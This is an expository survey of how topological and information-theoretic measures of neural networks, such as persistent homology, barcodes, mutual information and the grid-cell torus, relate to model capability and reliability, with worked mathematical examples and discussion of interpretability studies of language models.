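# Topological and information-theoretic measures of neural networks, and what they say about capability and reliability

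## What the measures are meant to capture, and the basic mathematics

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs become useful. Researchers usually judge a network by counting its right answers on a test, but they have also tried to judge networks by measuring what happens inside them. Some use topology, which studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of pieces and holes. Others use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to compute how much information about its input a network keeps and how compactly it represents that information. Both approaches produce one or a few numbers, which researchers can compute without knowing the right answers.

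### Why do without an answer key

Benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, lose their ability to separate the best models over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models (networks that read and write text) and found 29 on which the leading models' scores were too close to separate reliably. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. They then computed exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. This value was 0.7 or more for the 29 benchmarks.

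The count of 29 is less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks because it depends more on how the standard error is calculated. The formula uses the square root of the number of test questions instead of the number itself. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.82 with the square root and practically zero with the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

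A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students grade the full written solutions that two models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave to 146 competition problems. The standard was strict, and a single unjustified step was enough to reject a solution. The final answer was right in 117 cases (80.1%), but the graders accepted the reasoning in only 58 (39.7%). On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 13 answers were right, but the graders accepted none of the solutions behind them.

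Stronger models seem to do better here, though not perfectly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a set of 32 questions on which a baseline model's right answers had all rested on faulty reasoning. Among leading 2025 models, the share of right answers on this set that had the same fault ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5-thinking to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Ordinary questions would probably give lower rates. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found a related fault using machine-checked proofs. Models often wrote a proof containing a local logical error, then rejected the same inference when shown it alone.

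Researchers therefore want measures that draw on more than a network's answers. An early one used no test inputs. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that a predictor given only a network's parameters could estimate the accuracy of image classifiers surprisingly well, and could rank networks trained on a dataset the predictor had no access to. But the work relied on a collection of 120,000 networks whose accuracy was already known. Across the field, researchers can use a measure without knowing the correct answers, but they still need those answers to test whether the measure is meaningful, and any flaws in the benchmark then affect the result.

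### Capability and reliability

"Quality" covers both capability and reliability, and systems often do well on one but not the other. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, measured by benchmark scores or accuracy on new data. Reliability is how far people can depend on the system's outputs. A reliable system gives few false answers, states confidence that matches its accuracy, and behaves stably under adversarial inputs.

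*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures capability and reliability separately for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. It defines twelve reliability metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent can score well on one of these metrics, outcome consistency, without being capable. If an agent passes a task in a share p of repeated runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that always passes, while an agent that passes three times out of five scores 0.04.

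Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little. The models' stated confidence came to match their accuracy better, but their consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A measure that tracks capability could therefore fail to track reliability, and could even rise as consistency falls.

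Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and left out adversarial attacks, which are part of reliability in the wider sense. They also discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Removing these tasks improved almost all the agents' predictability scores, because an agent that confidently gives a correct answer is scored as overconfident if the key is wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the same four headings and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

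These measures do not all capture a single agreed quantity. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a formula but acknowledges that no consensus definition exists. IQ tests, the obvious candidate, transfer badly to machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can train a system on each subtest separately, and that training datasets are now so large that it is hard to tell whether they contain the test.

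Even capability alone can almost, but not entirely, be reduced to one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a single score that predicts its benchmark results well, but warns that one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at interpreting images. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and by the standard statistical rule only one factor was worth keeping. But when Zhu predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest, three factors did slightly better than one with linear models, while one did better than three with tree-based models. A general capability score is therefore a reasonable target for an internal measure, as long as it isn't treated as the whole of capability.

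### What there is to measure inside a network

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function φ:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(W⁽ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

The vector a⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation of layer l for that input. A layer with 1,000 units maps each input to a point in 1,000-dimensional space, so 500 inputs give a cloud of 500 points. Most of the topological measures start from a cloud like this.

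Training sets the weights and biases. The training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong, averages it over the training examples, and changes the weights and biases in small steps that lower the average. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good results on new ones. The difference in performance between training examples and new examples is called the generalisation gap.

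Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every token has its own activation at each layer, so even a single sentence yields a point cloud. Most current language models also contain attention heads, with several running in parallel in each layer. For each token, a head computes non-negative weights that add up to 1 over the tokens available to it, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the current one. The weights of one head form a table with a row and a column for each token, which a researcher can treat as a graph.

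### Shape: the four corners of a square

A finite set of points has no holes, and each point is a separate piece. Getting a shape from the set requires joining points that are close together, and "close" depends on a choice of scale. Persistent homology avoids this choice by going through all the scales and recording when pieces and holes appear and disappear. The definitions below follow the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023).

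A simplex is a point, an edge between two points, a filled triangle on three, a solid tetrahedron on four, or the equivalent in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that includes every face of each of its members, so a complex that contains a filled triangle also contains its edges and corners. The Vietoris-Rips filtration builds one complex for every scale t, with a simplex for each set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most t. Increasing t can add simplices but never removes them, so each complex contains the ones at smaller scales.

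Take the four corners of a square with sides of length 1. Its diagonals have length √2, about 1.41.

| Scale t | What the complex contains | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 1 | four separate points | 4 | 0 |
| 1 up to 1.41 | the points and the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.41 and above | all of these, both diagonals, four triangles and the solid tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

The counts in the last two columns are Betti numbers, which are computed using homology: β₀ counts pieces, β₁ counts loops, and β₂ counts enclosed cavities. A cycle is a set of edges in which every corner touches an even number of edges. β₁ is the number of independent cycles left after discounting those that run around filled triangles, since these have no hole inside. At scale 1 the four sides form one cycle and the complex has no triangles, so β₁ = 1. At scale 1.41 there are six edges on four connected corners, which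 gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 independent cycles. The outlines of the four filled triangles account for all three (the fourth outline is a combination of the others), so β₁ drops to 0. The triangles would enclose a cavity, but the solid tetrahedron enters at the same scale and fills it.

A barcode is a list of intervals that records the same history. The square has four bars in H₀, which tracks pieces. All four start at 0, three end at scale 1 when the pieces merge, and one never ends. H₁, which tracks loops, has a single bar from 1 to about 1.41. Total persistence, the summed length of the finite bars, is 3 for the pieces and about 0.41 for the loop. If the square were twice as large, all these lengths would double, which matters when comparing two networks whose activations differ in size. How to handle scale is one of several practical choices behind any published barcode.

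Barcodes are fairly robust to noise. If one corner of the square moves by a hundredth of a unit, the ends of these bars shift by at most a hundredth. Analysts usually treat long bars as real structure and short ones as artifacts of sampling, although the theoretical basis for this convention is unclear.

Homology also doesn't capture many features of a shape. Ballester and colleagues give the example of a decision region, the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one label. Outliers in the training data can add a separate piece to that region, which raises β₀ by one, or an odd bulge, which leaves every Betti number unchanged.

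### Information: a noisy bit

The entropy of a random variable X is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X, and the result is in bits, or in nats with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

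I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose someone sends a fair bit X through a channel that flips it 10% of the time, and Y comes out. Before looking at Y the receiver is uncertain by 1 bit. Afterwards the receiver has a best guess that is right nine times out of ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

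The channel therefore carries about 0.53 bits. Corrupting a tenth of the bits destroys nearly half the information because the output does not show which bits were corrupted.

A channel that flips a bit 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that flips it 10% of the time, because the receiver can reverse every bit that arrives. Mutual information measures dependence, not correctness, so a layer could hold a lot of information about the right answer while the network's output is wrong. The definition extends to the information that several sources provide jointly. Synergy is the part of that information that only the combination provides.

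In the coin example, all the probabilities are known. Nobody knows the probability distribution of a network's activations, so researchers have to estimate these quantities from samples, and the estimates can be inaccurate.

### Grades of evidence

Claims that an internal measure "predicts" capability or reliability rest on evidence of very different strength.

Correlation across models is the weakest and most common kind of evidence. Researchers compute the measure for a set of networks and check whether it rises and falls with their scores. Rank correlation uses only the order of the networks. A value of 1 means the measure and the scores put the networks in the same order, −1 means they put them in opposite orders, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way.

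Larger models tend to score higher, so almost anything that increases with size will correlate with the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 language models in which a "comprehension" factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Release date creates the same problem among recent models, whose sizes are mostly unpublished. Zhu found that it explained half the variation in the leading factor, an R squared of 0.505. R squared, or explained variance, is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from others. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell by 14.9 percentage points from 74.5%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance.

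Correlation after controlling for size or training settings is therefore worth much more. Partial correlation is the correlation between two quantities once the part of each that a third predicts has been taken out. Suppose a measure correlates at 0.8 with model size, benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with size, and the measure and the scores correlate at 0.6 with each other. The partial correlation is then

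(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.09

and an apparently solid link has all but gone. Something like this happened to Akhtar and colleagues with their own data. Much-cited benchmarks looked more worn out, but once they controlled for the age of the benchmark the link was weak (0.22) and no longer statistically significant.

Two papers use finer methods to control for training settings. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a rank correlation that varies one setting at a time and averages the results, so that a measure doesn't score higher merely because it tracks which of several settings changed. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses the mutual information between the measure and generalisation given the settings, divided by the uncertainty about generalisation that remains once the settings are known.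 This second test is meant to get closer to causes, but it can only remove the influence of recorded settings.

Prediction on unseen models or data is a harder test. The researcher fixes the rule on one set of networks, benchmarks or questions and applies it to another, as Zhu did by hiding one benchmark at a time. When the target is a number, R squared measures how well the rule predicts the unseen cases, and it is negative if the rule does worse than guessing the average. When the target is a yes or no, such as whether an answer is false, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Rabanser and colleagues calculated AUROC for the confidence that agents stated in their own work. On one of their two benchmarks, it did not improve noticeably in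 recent models, even though confidence matched accuracy better on average than before.

The strongest evidence comes from intervention, in which the researcher changes the quantity itself, by altering the activations or adding a term to the training loss, and checks whether capability or reliability changes with it. Even this can mislead. For example, a penalty meant to shorten the bars of a barcode may simply shrink all the activations. How much evidence is enough depends on the use. A detector of false answers only has to work on unseen cases, for whatever reason, but a plan to improve networks by raising or lowering a measure needs support from a successful intervention.

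## Computing the shape of neural activity, with grid cells as the worked case

One of the clearest shapes that persistent homology has revealed in neural activity is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, found in the activity of rats' grid cells. These cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that helps the animal keep track of its position. Each grid cell fires at many places on the floor, which form a hexagonal pattern. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing and orientation make up a module, but their patterns are shifted by different amounts.

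The pattern repeats in two directions, so the module's joint activity returns to its starting state when a rat walks far enough along either one. The states therefore form a torus, a surface that closes on itself in two directions. Theorists had predicted this shape before anyone could record enough cells to look for it. In their models, called continuous attractor networks, the connections between cells confine the joint activity to a small, continuous set of states. Analysts therefore expected a barcode with one long bar in H₀, two in H₁ for the two ways around the torus, and one in H₂ for the hollow inside.

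### From spikes to a barcode

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 cells in three rats with silicon probes. To choose cells for the analysis, they grouped those with similar firing patterns into six modules and dropped the ones that also responded to head direction, because direction would add a dimension to the shape and probably require more cells than they had. That left 65 to 149 cells per module in the recordings of rats foraging in an open arena.

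Each point in the cloud represents a moment in time, and each dimension is one cell's firing rate, so a module of 149 cells gives a cloud in 149 dimensions. Gardner and colleagues smoothed every cell's spikes over about 50 milliseconds, sampled the firing rates every 50 milliseconds, and discarded moments when the rat was moving slower than 2.5 cm per second. In a language model, each dimension is the activation of one unit in a layer, and each point is a token or a whole prompt.

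They then kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, put all the cells on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to reduce the data to the six directions along which it varied most. Six makes sense in theory because a hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves, and each wave needs a sine and a cosine. The data supported this choice, since the rat's position explained little of the variation in later components. But the two long loops also stood out most clearly with six, and an analyst without a theory could easily pick whichever number gives the most attractive barcode.

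Fifteen thousand points were still too many, so the next step reduced them to 1,200. For each point i, Gardner and colleagues turned the cosine distance d to a near neighbour j into a strength:

m′ᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/σᵢ)

They set σᵢ separately for each point so that its strengths to its k nearest neighbours added up to log₂ k. A point in a sparse region gets a larger σ, so even distant neighbours count as close. They made the strengths symmetric with mᵢⱼ = m′ᵢⱼ + m′ⱼᵢ − m′ᵢⱼm′ⱼᵢ, then repeatedly picked the point most strongly connected to the points not yet chosen, which favours dense parts of the cloud over stray points. Finally, they recomputed the strengths for the 1,200 chosen points and used −log m as the distance between two points.

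Gardner and colleagues built a Vietoris-Rips filtration from these distances and used the software Ripser to compute its persistent cohomology. This produces the same barcode as persistent homology and also supplies a map from the data to a circle for each H₁ bar. The computation also requires choosing an arithmetic for counting cycles. The rule that a cycle has an even number of edges at every corner is arithmetic modulo 2. Gardner and colleagues worked modulo 47, which can distinguish a torus from a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside. Both surfaces have Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1 modulo 2, but the Klein bottle has 1, 1 and 0 modulo 47.

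### How firm is the torus?

In the open arena, all six modules produced the expected four long bars. Gardner and colleagues then shifted each cell's spike train by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. This keeps each cell's own rhythm but breaks the timing between cells. The four bars in the real data were longer than any in the shuffled data. Gardner and colleagues caution that this comparison is a rule of thumb, because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

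The torus also appeared under two other conditions. On a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, the hexagonal patterns of single cells became distorted, but the barcodes still had the four long bars. During sleep, when the rat gets no outside information about its location, the torus appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four of the six in slow-wave sleep. One module, with 72 cells, showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because it had too few cells. Another, with 111 cells, showed none in slow-wave sleep only. Gardner and colleagues then sorted that module's cells by their firing rhythm when the rat was awake, and the 69 cells that fire in bursts did give a torus. This is weaker evidence than the other modules provide, because they divided the module only after finding no torus in the whole.

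A barcode with the right four bars doesn't prove that the shape is a torus, because a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same Betti numbers. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* sets out the conditions under which homology does identify a torus. The shape must be two-dimensional everywhere, orientable, and free of edges and singular points, and a barcode alone cannot establish all of this.

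Gardner and colleagues therefore used the two circle maps to assign each moment a pair of angles, which give the position of the neural activity on the torus. The axes met at 60 degrees, as a hexagonal pattern requires, and the great majority of cells fired around a single position on the torus. When the rat moved from the arena to the track, the centre of a cell's firing field on the torus moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees for randomly paired cells. Position on the torus also predicted a cell's spikes better than position on the floor in five of the six modules. For this test they built the torus from a different session and left out the cell they were predicting, so the predictions were made on unseen data. They did not intervene by pushing the activity off the torus to see whether the rat lost its way.

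Later work examined what the finding depends on. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, analysed real recordings and a simple model, and concluded that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear. Moving the spikes by about 100 milliseconds had little effect on their measure of how torus-like the data were. In simulations, *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* found that the number of cells also matters. To decide which bars were real, it used the largest-gap rule, which sorts the bars by length, finds the biggest drop between neighbours, and keeps everything above it. The rule is convenient, but it keeps some bars even when the data are noise, because a list of unequal bars always has a biggest drop.

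### Turning a barcode into a number

Comparing hundreds of networks by eye is impractical, so most studies reduce each barcode to a number. Total persistence is one such number. Persistence entropy measures how evenly that total is spread over the bars. If the finite bars have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, with sum L, then

E = −Σ (ℓᵢ/L) log₂(ℓᵢ/L)

Three bars of length 1 give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One bar of length 10 and two of length 1 give about 0.82 bits. Doubling every length leaves the value unchanged, which makes it easier to compare networks whose activations differ in size. But the largest possible value grows with the number of bars, so comparing clouds with different numbers of points requires a correction, such as dividing by the logarithm of the number of bars.

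The Wasserstein distance compares two barcodes by pairing the bars of one with the bars of the other. The mismatch of a pair is the larger of the shifts at its two ends. A bar can also stay unpaired, with a mismatch of half its length. The distance is calculated by raising each mismatch to a power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root, using the pairing that makes the result smallest. In the limit of large p, only the largest mismatch matters, and the result is called the bottleneck distance.

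The loop in the previous section's square has a bar from 1 to 1.41, and the loop in a square twice as large has a bar from 2 to 2.83. With p = 1, pairing these bars gives a total of 1.41, while leaving both unpaired gives 0.21 + 0.41 = 0.62. The distance is the smaller total, 0.62, so the loops are left unpaired even though the squares differ only in size. Analysts who want to compare shape alone have to rescale the point clouds first.

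A minimal spanning tree gives a shortcut for computing H₀. It is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. One way to build it is to go through the possible edges from shortest to longest, keeping an edge only if it joins two pieces that are still separate. In the filtration, these are exactly the edges at which two pieces merge and an H₀ bar ends. A cloud of n points therefore has n − 1 finite H₀ bars, and their lengths are the lengths of the tree's edges. The square's tree has three edges of length 1, which matches its H₀ total persistence of 3.

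Total H₀ persistence is therefore the length of the minimum spanning tree. Four points in a row, one unit apart, have the same three H₀ bars as the square, so H₀ cannot distinguish a closed ring from an open chain. The total also depends on how many points the analyst sampled and how spread out they are.

### Where the calculation can mislead

By the stability theorem, small errors in the data change a barcode only slightly. If every point moves by at most ε, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε, and the bottleneck distance between the old and new barcodes is also at most 2ε.

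The theorem gives no such protection against outliers. A fifth point in the middle of the square is 0.71 from each corner, so when the four sides appear at scale 1, each immediately forms a filled triangle with the middle point, and the loop never exists. In a larger sample, an outlier can shorten the loop's bar considerably without removing it. A hundred evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have an H₁ bar from 0.06 to about 1.75, and adding one point at the centre ends it at 1. This is one reason Gardner and colleagues favoured dense regions when they thinned out their data, although the same procedure could hide real structure in states that the network rarely enters.

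Changing the metric can also change the barcode substantially. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two activations, so it treats all points on a ray from the origin as one point. With Euclidean distance, a unit with a very large range can stretch a ring into a thin ellipse, whose loop closes early because its long sides are close together. Two studies that use different metrics can therefore correctly report different barcodes for the same layer.

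A subtler problem is that the distances between points can become nearly equal in high dimensions. Suppose the coordinates of the points are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In d dimensions, the typical distance between two points is about √(2d), while the standard deviation of the distances stays near 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical distance is 44.7 and the standard deviation is around 2% of that, so nearly all the edges enter the filtration at nearly the same scale.

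Even weak noise can hide a clear shape in this way. Take a ring of radius 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 1,000 coordinates. The noise alone puts two neighbouring points about √20, or 4.47, apart. Points on opposite sides of the ring are about √(20 + 4), or 4.90, apart, only about 10% further. Reducing the dimension first removes most of this noise. Gardner and colleagues found that they needed this step to demonstrate the torus robustly.

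Random clouds also produce loops and cavities, and larger samples usually produce more of them, so a count of bars means little without a null model. One null model shifts each cell's spikes independently, which destroys all coordination between cells. If the real data show more structure than this null, the coordination matters, but it need not take the form of a torus. The equivalent for a layer of an artificial network is to shuffle each unit's values across inputs. Many ordinary data sets would also show more structure than these shuffled versions, so a stricter test compares the real cloud with a random one that has the same correlations between units.

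Time and memory limit what researchers can compute. A set of 1,000 points has 499,500 possible edges, about 166 million possible triangles and about 41 billion possible tetrahedra. Computing H₀ requires only the edges. H₁ also requires the triangles, because these fill loops, and H₂ requires the tetrahedra. Good software avoids building most of them, and analysts can stop the filtration at a maximum scale, but they usually still have to subsample the points. Repeating the analysis on several subsamples shows how much the result depends on the choice of points.

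Persistent homology can respond to geometry as well as topology. *On the effectiveness of persistent homology* (2022) examines what the method can detect, and the related literature includes work on curvature, which changes when a shape is bent. A flat disc and a patch of a sphere have the same Betti numbers, yet points sampled from them can give bars of different lengths. Short bars can therefore carry information. But when a summary of the barcode correlates with a network's accuracy, the correlation could come from curvature, density or size rather than holes.

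### Circles and curves in language models

Researchers found the best-known shapes in language models by other methods. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, a small early language model, three of the groups produced circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months.

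They also scored the groups automatically. One score is the smallest mutual information between the two axes of a plane over all rotations, which is low when the plane can be split into two independent quantities. Using this score together with a second one, they ranked the three circles 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

A model can represent weekdays or months in a circle and still be bad at calculating with them. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

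In the two larger models, interventions showed that the circles affect the answers. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the other day. By the standards of the previous section, this is stronger evidence that a network uses the shape than the grid-cell study provides, although that study provides stronger evidence that the shape is continuous.

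Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same strength in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

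Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at an early layer and measured the effect later in the network. The effect was small near each day and large in between, as it would be for seven separate states. In ordinary web text, the activations for a given weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. With that shift removed, the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently.

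A barcode could help with this dispute if the analyst looks at more than the longest H₁ bar. The table gives the bars for three idealised point clouds.

| Cloud | Finite H₀ bars | H₁ bar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points around a circle of radius 1 | 99 of length 0.06 | 0.06 to 1.75 |
| Seven tight clusters, evenly spaced on the same circle | six of length about 0.87, the rest very short | about 0.87 to 1.95 |
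| 100 points along an open line, 0.06 apart | 99 of length 0.06 | none |

Both circular clouds have a long-lived loop. The six long H₀ bars and the loop's late start reveal the clusters.

The open line in the last row has no long finite bars, and a real example comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six principal components capturing 95% of the variance. They found the curve through dictionary features and used principal component analysis to see its shape. Persistent homology would have been a poor tool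 for this search because a curve with two loose ends has one piece and no holes, the same as a shapeless blob. It might even have produced a false loop where the curve passes close to itself.

The extra dimensions let the model rotate the curve for the current count to align it, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The model can then detect that the end of the line is near. This rotation would be impossible if the count lay along a single direction. A linear predictor could still recover the count from the activations with an R squared of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not mean that the representation is a straight line.

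Gurnee and colleagues also tested the curve by intervention. Removing its six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where a line break came next, and substituting the average activation for a different count changed where the model broke the line. They used what they had learned to make the model fail by inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. This drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried did much less harm. A follow-up on open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks.

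### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

Descriptions in terms of rings and surfaces often assume that the points lie near a manifold, a space that looks flat and has the same dimension around every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* for token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to its tokens before any further processing. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of each token. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, this count grows roughly as rᵈ, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise.

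All four models in the study (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) had tokens that failed the manifold test, and all but Pythia also had tokens that failed the looser one. The test cannot distinguish a singularity from a smooth surface that bends very sharply. A result about embeddings also may not hold in later layers, where the weekday circle and the counting curve appear.

Persistent homology works on any finite set of points with distances, so it doesn't require a manifold. An analyst assumes a manifold when inferring a named shape, such as a torus, from the bars, and the work of Robinson and colleagues makes that step harder to justify for language models. They also argue that prompts containing the irregular tokens should produce less stable answers, which would connect the shape of the embeddings to reliability. They support this with a theorem about generic transformers,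 the type of network behind most language models. The theorem gives conditions under which the irregularities persist into the output, but not how often a user would notice the effect.

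## How shape changes across layers and during training

A barcode describes the activations of one layer at one point in training. But each layer transforms the activations it receives, and training changes the layers, so researchers have also tracked how the shape of the activations changes from layer to layer and during training.

### Untangling two classes

The cleanest results come from small classifiers and artificial data. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) built three data sets, each with two tangled classes whose Betti numbers were known. In the first, class A is nine separate discs, and class B is a larger disc with nine holes that hold them. In the second, nine solid rings of class A interlock with nine solid rings of class B. In the third, nine hollow spheres of class A each enclose a class B ball and sit inside a larger class B sphere. Class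 A therefore has nine pieces in every data set, plus nine loops in the second and nine cavities in the third.

They trained networks of up to ten layers with three different activation functions (the φ in the formula for a layer). ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaky ReLU multiplies them by 0.2, and tanh maps values smoothly to between −1 and 1. For each design, they collected at least 30 networks that classified every training point correctly and got about 0.01% of new points wrong. They then computed the Betti numbers of each class at every layer.

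Layers stretch and shrink the data, so distances in different layers aren't directly comparable. Naitzat and colleagues avoided this problem by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours and defining the distance between two points as the number of links on the shortest path between them. They chose k and the scale so that the input data had the correct Betti numbers, then used the same values for every layer.

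The Betti numbers fell from layer to layer, and by the output each class was nearly always a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, and with tanh they sometimes rose for a layer or two. The interlocking rings took the most layers to simplify. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the last few layers.

The same pattern appeared in real data, including images of handwritten digits. Naitzat and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and trained ten-layer networks to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the zeros at the finest of three scales.

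| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |
| leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same input has 6 features in total at the next scale up and 1 at the coarsest scale, so nearly all the features in the table are fine detail. Nobody knows the true shape of the set of handwritten zeros.

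### Why an invertible map cannot do this

A homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) leaves every Betti number unchanged. Suppose class A occupies two stretches of a line, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and class B lies between them, from −0.5 to 0.5. Any homeomorphism of the line either keeps the order of the points or reverses it, so class B stays in the middle and no single cut-off separates the classes. The map |x| folds the line at zero, which lays one piece of class A on top of the other, and a cut-off at 0.75 then separates the classes. A network can compute this fold with two ReLU units, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

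A tanh layer is a homeomorphism onto its output as long as its weight matrix doesn't merge any points. A ReLU layer isn't, because it can send a whole region to a single point. Tanh networks still simplify the data's topology, though more slowly than ReLU networks, and Naitzat and colleagues attribute this simplification to rounding. For example, a computer stores tanh(20) as exactly 1, so distinct large inputs end up at the same value.

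Rounding may not be the full explanation. A layer with fewer units than the one before can fold the data whatever its activation function, and the networks in the study narrow to two units at the end. An invertible map can also squash a ring until points on opposite sides become nearest neighbours. The loop then disappears from the computed topology, although the ring still has a hole.

A network can also classify well without merging pieces. The map from x to (x, x²) keeps all the points in the example distinct, so class A still has two pieces, but a horizontal line at height 0.5 now separates the classes. Experiments show that trained networks usually simplify the data anyway.

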